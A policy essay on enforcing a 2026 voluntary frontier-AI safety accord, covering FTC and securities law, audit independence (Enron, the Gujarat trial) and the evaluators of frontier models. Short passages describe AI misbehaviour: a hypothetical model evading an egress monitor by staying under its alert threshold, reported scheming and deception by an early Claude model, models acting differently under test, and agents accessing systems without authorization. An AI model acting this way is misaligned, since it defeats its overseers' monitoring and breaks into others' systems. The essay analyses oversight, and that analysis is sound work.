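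Lawyers made this point about the safety pledges that seven AI companies gave the Biden White House in 2023. An article that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published at the time described the pledge as a "representation in commerce", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and similar state authorities could enforce. The article came from BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes and so has a reason to see them as enforceable, but the legal principle is sound.

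The federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC set out what it must show:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead customers who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers choose or do.

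The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the agency acts.

Vague wording causes trouble at the first two steps. A lawyer can't easily show that "robust internal controls" is false, because the phrase has no agreed meaning. Courts call loose praise of this kind puffery and assume that sensible buyers don't rely on it. Whether controls work "as intended" is at least a factual question, but the company decides what was intended. The accord's reference to "an independent external auditor or evaluator" is the easiest part to test, because a lawyer can check whether the company has hired one. The freedom that Wheeler objects to also weakens the legal remedy, because a company that says less about what it will check gives the FTC fewer statements to challenge.

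Section 5 also covers unfair practices, which do not require a false statement. The FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. This standard might fit a case about a model that broke into someone's systems, but the case would be based on the break-in and would hardly need the accord.

### A missing auditor, taken through the FTC

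Before December, a case about the auditor would have failed at once because the accord set no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, all six companies pledged that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

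Suppose Birch, the invented signatory that keeps the accord with three checks a year, breaks a commitment this time. In mid-December it writes on the page where it sells its models to banks, "An independent external auditor assesses our safety controls." By March it has not hired an auditor, and the sentence is still there.

The FTC would first need a statement by Birch. The White House published the list of deadlines on one of its X accounts, so Birch could say that the list was the government's description and not a promise by Birch. Birch could also argue that a document signed at the White House is politics rather than marketing. Neither argument works for the sales page, so the FTC would build its case on that page.

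Next, the agency would have to show that the sentence misleads reasonable customers. A bank's purchasing officer would take it to mean that an auditor exists, and none does. Materiality would be easy to show, because the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and Birch presumably put this one on the page to help sell the product.

To get the evidence, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents and answer questions. Here the accord would help the agency. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, argued that the Biden-era pledges would generate records of testing that could support FTC oversight. The internal teams, auditors and board committees of the 2026 accord should also leave a paper trail, and the FTC can demand papers that the public never sees. (Companies know this too, and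 some may ask their lawyers to commission the audits in the hope of keeping them confidential.)

If the commissioners voted to bring a complaint, Birch would probably settle. The usual result is a legally binding order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the false claim and may require outside assessments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, restricted its power to recover customers' money in court. But a company that violates the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

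Birch could easily have avoided all of this. If it had hired an evaluator on 30 December to look at one model for two weeks, the sentence on its sales page would arguably have been true. If it had hired nobody but deleted the sentence on 1 January, it would still have had no auditor, but the FTC would have had a much harder case. The agency would have had to treat the sentence as a broken promise about the future, and show that when Birch made the promise, it didn't mean to keep it or had no reasonable basis for it.

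### State law and investors

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices. State attorneys general enforce these laws, many of which also let customers sue. In California, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the deception, so the bank that paid Birch for an audited model might be able to sue, but a worried citizen would not.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court also considered whether public statements of good conduct can be treated as advertising. Nike had defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is false, even though they were part of a public controversy. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled. The decision is a fairly close precedent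 for statements about AI safety, at least in California, where most of the signatories have their headquarters.

Securities law applies when a company repeats the promise to investors. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, the commission or shareholders can sue over a false statement of material fact. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and shareholders must also show that they relied on it and lost money when the truth came out. The standard is stricter for companies selling shares to the public for the first time, because investors who buy under a registration statement containing a material falsehood don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false.

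This matters for Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" and that it is unclear which laws apply, Duball reports. Such warnings protect a company because investors who have read them can't easily claim they were surprised, but not if the company presents something it knows has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a broadly similar case against Google's parent company, which had reported no material change in its risks after finding a software flaw that exposed users' data. A signatory runs a similar risk if it tells investors that an outside auditor checks its controls while knowing that the auditor has found them broken.

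This is the route a listed company has most reason to fear, because investors have more money at stake than most customers and have better lawyers. But the rules protect shareholders, and a company that tells them frankly it has abandoned the accord has not deceived them and owes them nothing under those rules.

### Khan's doubts about self-policing and about the FTC

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair who called the technology industry's self-regulation a proven failure, argued more fully against the accord in that ABC interview. She compared the AI companies to the social media companies of a decade ago, which she said had also suggested that existing law didn't fit their new technology and offered to police themselves. She said it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook". She wanted Congress to legislate, as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

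She is right that the offer is the same and that it again comes before any statute, though the comparison doesn't fit in every respect. The accord contains no claim that existing law doesn't apply to AI, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules three weeks earlier.

Khan also has doubts about the FTC itself. In the week of the signing, the agency confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, covering possible deception and harm to consumers. Khan advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said that Trump alone decides what it does. Khan isn't neutral, since she opposes this administration and Ferguson often dissented when she ran the agency. But if her account of the agency's independence is correct, Trump could stop the FTC from bringing the case, even though he cannot excuse a company on the public's behalf.

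However, Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the targets reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. He writes that the FTC can enforce commitments like the accord's and "will be watching". FTC enforcement also matters more because the alternatives are weak. He cites Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal statute applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer, and an agent's developer may not have intended the access.

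Ferguson's record is mixed. Under Khan, the FTC penalized Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, because customers could use its product to write fake reviews. Ferguson objected, and the agency canceled the order under his leadership. By September 2026 he was mocking the idea that a company could blame its tool for doing what someone told it to do. A case against Birch would fit both positions, since it would punish a company for its own false statement rather than for what a customer did with a general-purpose model.

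He is now also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies, so he knows exactly what they promised. He also has a reason not to announce that one of them has broken a promise, because he would be partly responsible for the failure.

State attorneys general and private investors don't answer to the president, so anyone who shares Khan's doubt has more reason to rely on them than on the FTC.

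### The administration's informal power

So far the accord looks weak, with only a few grounds for legal action after a false statement. But the administration that signed it has other ways to hurt these companies and has used them.

In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described how the administration says AI should not be regulated but shapes the industry by intervening in particular companies' affairs. It uses export controls, voluntary testing and the rules for selling to the government, with few published standards. Axios observed that without clear rules, companies may have to deal with "personalities and broader politics as much as policy".

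The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, arguing that AI companies now need government approval in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Altman publicly said the government had requested. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August it reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it.

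The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party. Most of this sequence doesn't depend on its judgment, but calling it "licensing" does. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed because it feared being treated like Anthropic, though the timing makes that easy to believe. A real licensing system would also have an application, a standard and a right of appeal. According to the article, the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is to a president exercising this power alone and in secret.

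These events qualify one of Wheeler's premises. In June the Commerce Department took a model away from the public, so someone outside the company can evidently intervene before a model does harm. This is a cruder power than telling a company like Birch to test its other five models, but the threat of using it could easily get a company to run such tests.

The "Super Intelligence Force", a task force Trump announced on 4 October, has added to the pressure. It is the closest thing yet to the committee he promised at the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. Within days it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior in their products, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive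 a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force has 120 days from mid-October to decide how the government should handle AI, and it has commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The harshest use of federal power against a signatory began before the accord. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is mainly meant to keep out suppliers an enemy could use to sabotage military systems, and it can shut a company out of defense work.

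The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, and the courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

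Amodei signed the accord four days after losing that appeal. Nobody outside the company knows how much the loss influenced him, and he had his own reasons for wanting safety commitments. But it is odd to call his promise to the government "voluntary" when his company is in court with that government over the company's right to keep doing business.

### Whether pressure strengthens the accord

One answer is that it does. The text sets no penalties, but a company deciding whether to hire an auditor also has to consider that the administration has taken one developer's models off the market and held back another's. The December deadlines support this view. About nine weeks after the signing, a meeting with the task force produced five dated commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds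 heft" to a nonbinding agreement. On this view, "morally binding" is a polite way of saying that the administration will remember which companies kept their word.

The other answer is that this kind of pressure makes companies afraid of the administration without making them more likely to keep the accord. The threat of punishment deters a breach only to the extent that breaking the accord makes punishment more likely. Suppose an export ban would cost Birch $1 billion. If breaking the accord raised the chance of a ban from 2% to 20%, the threat would give Birch a reason to comply worth 0.18 × $1 billion = $180 million. If the chance were 20% either way, because it depended on how well Birch's chief executive got on with the president, the threat would give Birch no reason to comply. Birch would fear a ban just as much, but it would spend its money on lobbyists instead of auditors.

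Anthropic's experience supports the second answer. The Pentagon punished the company for insisting on limits to the use of its models, which is closer to too much caution than too little. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safest to avoid annoying the government, and that a careful safety policy might even be a liability.

The two answers probably hold for different parts of the accord. Pressure works well on commitments that an official can check with one question, such as whether a company has an auditor by 31 December. It works less well on how many models the auditor examines, or how thoroughly. The task force could press companies on those points too, but if it does so privately, outsiders won't know whether it asked the same of every company. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January, and the administration responds the same way regardless of which company it is,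 the case for the first answer will be much stronger.

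## Who decides what the controls and audits check

By 31 December each of the six companies is supposed to have hired an external auditor. How much the audits help depends on who sets the criteria, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine, who reads the report, and what happens if the report is bad. The same questions apply to the accord's other three layers, and the accord settles few of them.

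### One fault in four layers

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can break into a dummy network. The model isn't supposed to reach the internet, so a program blocks outgoing connections, and it alerts an engineer if the model makes more than 50 attempts in an hour. One night the model makes 40 attempts an hour for six hours. On its last attempt it gets out through a server that someone had left open for software updates, and the program doesn't alert anyone because the model never made more than 50 attempts in an hour.

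The alert is an internal control, and the engineers who built it also set its threshold at 50, because a lower one would wake someone every night over harmless errors. Under the accord, companies are to ensure their models don't get into systems in unintended ways, so the company has plainly failed, but it was free to choose the threshold that allowed the failure.

The internal team then tests the alert by simulating 60 attempts, and it goes off. Auditors distinguish between a control's design (whether it would catch the problem if it worked) and its operation (whether it works). Under the accord, the internal team and the external auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which covers only operation. A good team would question the threshold of 50 anyway. Whether anyone listens depends on whom the team reports to and whether it can delay a release, and the accord specifies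 neither. In a bank, the equivalent team usually reports to a chief risk officer who is independent of the trading desks, but at an AI developer it could report to the executive whose launch it would delay.

The company negotiates the external auditor's contract. Software companies already buy a similar audit, called SOC 2. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five categories, of which only security is compulsory. The company decides whether to include the other four and designs its own controls to meet the criteria. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "type 2" report also covers how they worked over several months. Either type might satisfy a loose reading of the accord, although its word "operating" suggests type 2. An auditor who looked only at one day in January would miss the night in the example. An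 auditor with only a customer's access to the model would also miss it, because the evidence is in the connection logs.

The reports then go to the board committee. Its members are part-time directors who may meet four times a year and mostly read summaries. They are to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord doesn't set a deadline or specify whether the model can stay on sale in the meantime. Stock exchanges define an independent director of a listed company roughly as someone who neither works for the company nor receives large payments from it. The accord doesn't define the term for unlisted companies.

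The accord doesn't mention that directors could be sued for ignoring a report to the committee that a control is broken. In Delaware, where several of the signatories are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings or who never set up a way to receive them. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders rarely win these cases, since they have to show bad faith. Still, a real strength of the accord's fourth layer is that committee members who receive such a report in writing have a personal reason to act on it.

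In the table, "company" means that the accord leaves the answer to the signatory.

| Layer | Who sets the criteria | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who decides on access | Who reads the report | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Company, around three named areas and hacking | Company | Company | Board committee | Company |
| Internal team | Company | Company | Company | Board committee | The team makes sure of a fix |
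| External auditor | Company | Company | Company, by contract | Board committee | The committee makes sure of a fix |
| Board committee | Company | Company | Company, beyond the reports the committee must get | Nobody outside | Company |

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (June 2026), about Trump's executive order on pre-release testing, says accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and a way to compare conduct with public expectations and stated commitments. The accord promises independent evaluation but leaves the standards to the companies and provides no transparency, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

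### Enron had all four layers

The accord's vocabulary comes from financial auditing. An auditor of a listed American company checks its accounts against generally accepted accounting principles, which a private board writes and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes as authoritative. The company has to make many judgments in applying these principles, but it can't write its own definition of profit for the auditor to use.

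The collapse of Enron, a Houston energy company, shows both the value and the limits of common standards. Enron kept debt off its books by placing it in partnerships that its own finance staff helped run. The rules then let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital, among other conditions. In November 2001 Enron admitted that a partnership called Chewco had fallen short of the 3%. It restated more than four years of accounts, which cut its reported profits by nearly $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The 3% rule was a poor one, and Enron had designed deals around it. But because the rule contained a number, people could establish that Enron had broken it, which they couldn't have done if the rule had only required controls to be "robust".

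Enron also had every layer the accord asks for: internal controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board audit committee, chaired by an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also taken over much of the internal audit work. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit services. When a member of Andersen's technical standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

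Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began investigating. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Until then the large accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another, and Deloitte had given Andersen a clean review around the time Enron collapsed. The act changed three things that bear on the accord:

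- It created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from the work.
- It made auditors more independent. An audit firm can no longer sell a client most kinds of consulting or do its internal audit, and the lead partner has to rotate off the account after five years. A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which takes those decisions away from the managers.
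- It made executives personally liable. The chief executive and the finance chief certify the company's financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies the auditor gives its own opinion on them, including on their design.

The accord has a board committee but none of these protections. No executive has to certify anything, and a signatory could have one firm serve as both its internal team and its external auditor, as Enron did, if it interpreted "independent" loosely.

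Sarbanes-Oxley didn't make every audit reliable. Companies still pay their auditors, and in 2023 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate among all audits is probably lower, since inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. It is also unfair to expect a one-page accord to match rules that Congress added almost 70 years after it first required listed companies to have audits. But Enron is good evidence that a company can have all four layers and still deceive everyone who relies on them.

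### Facebook's privacy audits

A closer precedent involves Facebook, one of the signatories. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found that they had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users, and it didn't tell the public until 2018.

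PwC largely tested the controls that Facebook's managers described to it. That is a legitimate kind of audit and close to what the accord asks of its external auditor.

The FTC changed the terms in its 2019 settlement with Meta. The FTC now has to approve the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and can't rely mainly on what managers assert. A committee of independent directors oversees the privacy program, and Mark Zuckerberg has to certify compliance personally every quarter. The frontier AI accord that Zuckerberg signed is much weaker than the privacy order his company already follows. Meta still pays the assessor, so the FTC was able to improve the terms without finding someone else to pay.

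### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

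The economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly left about half under the existing system and changed four things for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a price negotiated with the plant.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the same measurements.
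4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the engineers.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number their clients needed.

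Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some of the same firms were auditing plants in both groups and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation for the false readings. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. This is a small effect by statistical convention, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without tightening any limit on the plants.

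In a separate experiment with the same regulator, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections at a random set of plants, and average emissions barely fell. The regulator was already inspecting the plants it suspected most, so the extra visits found few extreme polluters. More checking doesn't necessarily help much, and that includes the tests an AI company announces it has run.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. In the trial, the researchers made all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the engineers who repeated the measurements. The trial therefore doesn't quite prove that auditors shouldn't work for the companies they audit, although it is often cited as proof.

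The analogy with AI also has limits. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, while the accord's auditors report to the company's own board. A plant has a legal emissions limit in milligrams per cubic meter, but there is no such limit on a model's ability to hack. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors to match at random, whereas the accord has six signatories and only a handful of groups can test frontier models well. Measurements are in one way easier to repeat with AI, because a second evaluator can run the same tests on the same version of a model. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so both evaluators could get the same wrong result.

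There is also no evidence that evaluators of frontier models invent results, as many of the Gujarat auditors evidently did. A developer can get a mild report without invented results by giving evaluators less time or less access. Assigning auditors centrally wouldn't prevent this unless whoever assigned them also set the terms of access.

The companies could copy part of the Gujarat design without a new law. At their regular meetings on standards, they could agree to pay into a common fund and let an outside body choose each company's auditor and a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests. Nothing in the accord prevents this. A company that declined would have to explain why it preferred to choose its own auditor.

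### Who audits frontier models, and with what access

Few organizations have tested frontier models before release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research in London looks for signs that a model deceives its developers. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also test models. All four need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

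Access has varied widely even within one company. In April 2025 METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before release, and reported that it had too little time and information for a thorough evaluation. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and responded to questions about how it had trained the model. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, which gave OpenAI a veto over the findings. METR disclosed this condition.

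METR took no payment from developers for this work, so it didn't have the Gujarat auditors' financial conflict of interest. But it depended on the developers' goodwill for access to the next model.

Evaluators have also reported serious problems. In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice that May in its own report on the model and said it had largely fixed the problem before release. The third layer should work this way, but Anthropic could have ignored the advice and kept it private.

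These were evaluations of models. The accord's external layer covers controls, which outsiders have less experience checking. The nearest example is from October 2025, when Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of sabotaging its work. METR, which had received a fuller version than the public, broadly agreed with the conclusion and published its disagreements with parts of the argument. METR was judging whether Anthropic's reasoning held up, so this kind of review can address the design of the controls as well as their operation.

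No agreed standard defines what a frontier developer's controls must achieve, though several cover related matters. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a company to show that it has procedures for identifying and handling AI risks, but it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. BBB National Programs cites the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as a common point of reference. That framework is voluntary and has no pass mark either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several of the signatories have signed, comes closer to such a standard because it expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases, but developers still propose their own thresholds.

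In January 2026 a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is roughly the limited outside testing that existed at the time, and the highest would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. The accord mentions no levels, but a scale like this would let people compare audits without first agreeing on how safe a model has to be. If a signatory announced that its auditor had worked at the lowest level, the public would know not to rely much on a clean report.

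The December deadline gave the companies four weeks to hire from this small field. Accounting firms are an obvious alternative because they have the staff and are used to independence rules, but they have much less experience testing models. EY's advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), presents more active board oversight as a way to strengthen AI governance. EY sells audits, so it gains if boards take the advice. It has also long audited the accounts of Meta and Google's parent company. If either hired EY for this work as well, the firm would have more fees to lose by writing a harsh report.

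The FTC is reportedly investigating METR, and the FTC's chairman helps run the task force that follows up on the accord. A signatory might therefore hesitate to hire METR, however good its work is.

### What has happened since the signing

The "Super Intelligence Force" seems to have replaced both the overseer and the ten-person committee that Trump promised at the signing. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that Clayton and Ferguson would head the force. Stan reports that by December Clayton was chairman and the three vice chairs were Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor.

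Clayton used to chair the SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's members and supervises its work, so he knows what an audit regulator does. But nobody has announced plans to give the task force similar powers.

The four task force leaders named so far are all government officials. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Being consulted would not entitle any of them to see an auditor's report.

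The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for the report on AI risks, which Gold says will also cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. The 120-day period ends around 12 February 2027, after every deadline the task force has set for the companies.

As of 6 December, no signatory appears to have publicly announced an auditor hired under the accord or a new board committee for it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out on 30 September that the accord didn't name any auditors, and reports on the 3 December meeting didn't name any either. The companies still had more than three weeks to hire an auditor, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence that they were breaking their promise.

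Some of the companies already had part of the fourth layer. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments to keep the committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee had been independent for almost two years when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which is a reason not to expect too much of such committees. Meta has its privacy committee, and Google's parent company agreed in 2025 to create a board committee on risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit. Neither company set up its committee specifically to oversee frontier models. Since 2023 Anthropic has had a trust that can elect some of its directors, but the trust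 is not a committee overseeing controls. Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced a board committee for AI safety.

The White House statement on the December meeting is more specific than the accord about dates but, in places, vaguer about content. It says the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, whereas the accord gave three examples. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas". The board committees are to review their own companies' "compliance with the Accord", so the December pledges also leave that judgment to the companies.

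The companies may be planning to write common standards. The day before the signing, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies wanted to set up their own body, after first asking for federal oversight. They would reportedly model it on FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business, and it has those powers because federal law requires most brokers to join. An AI version without such a law could write standards, but a company that disliked them could leave. The body does not appear to have launched by 6 December.

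For now, each company must have its own "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month earlier, so a company can hire its auditor before it has written the standards the auditor will check.

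## How voluntary self-regulation has performed

The accord lets a company choose its own auditor and tests, whether lenient or strict. Its defenders expect the signatories to choose reasonably well, and some of the companies' actions in 2026 support that expectation.

### The case for the accord

Londono called the accord in many ways a positive step but warned in his title of "Questions Left Unanswered". Cato, a libertarian institute, has every reason to welcome a voluntary scheme, so his reservation is more informative than his praise.

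The accord is also already in place, while there is no federal law on frontier models. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, argues that American AI governance will mostly rely on industry self-regulation in the near term, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge agencies' rules, federal AI policy changes with each president, and the states are passing a patchwork of laws. But the article is describing structured self-regulatory organizations backed by the federal government, and the accord doesn't create one.

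Safety methods change quickly, which strengthens Shri Narayanan's point that the accord balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs. In October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for discovering flaws, could find together. By its own assessment, Anthropic met the goal almost three months early. If a 2025 rule had required every developer to run a bug bounty, it would have written the older method into law. However, a rule that set the required result, such as how many attacks the safeguards must stop, would have left Anthropic free to switch methods.

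Trump's main argument was competition with China. Rugaber and colleagues report that he described a race with a winner and a loser and no "second place". If American developers spend months in mandatory reviews while Chinese developers don't, the Americans may lose their lead, and with it much of their influence over how safe the leading models are. That is a serious argument against long delays before release, but a much weaker one for letting a company set its own pass mark, since a strict test needn't take longer than a lenient one, and an audit published a month after a release doesn't delay it.

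The best evidence for the accord's defenders is that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before the signing, after its own researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) describes the decision as one not to release Astra, rather than to delay it. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. The day after the Astra decision, Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes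 not training a model".

No law made OpenAI do this, but it also illustrates Wheeler's objection, because OpenAI set the standard itself. Outsiders know that Astra fell short but not by how much, or whether earlier models would have passed the same test. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that month, with a class action pending and a White House meeting the next day. The record of companies' earlier promises is better evidence of how they behave when fewer people are watching.

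### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

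The text defined the scope of oversight somewhat better than the accord does. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market and named several for comparison, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It also called for red-teamers to give significant attention to areas such as bias and models' ability to copy themselves. But a company that trailed the leaders could release one model after another without any of them being covered. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

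Critics noticed the lack of enforcement at once. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) called for deadlines, independent audits, monitoring, and consequences that companies and civil society would define together. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) predicted that the companies would probably break what she called a "handshake agreement". She was then a vice president of Mozilla, which competes with some of the signatories. The 2026 accord includes outside auditors, and the December pledges added some deadlines, but the accord still has no agreed consequences and gives civil society no role.

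Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. For each indicator, they searched what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

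| Share of indicators met | Companies that signed the 2026 accord | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI | |
| 80% | Anthropic | |
| 77% | Google | |
| 73% | | Microsoft |
| 67% | Meta | Amazon |
| 53% | | IBM |
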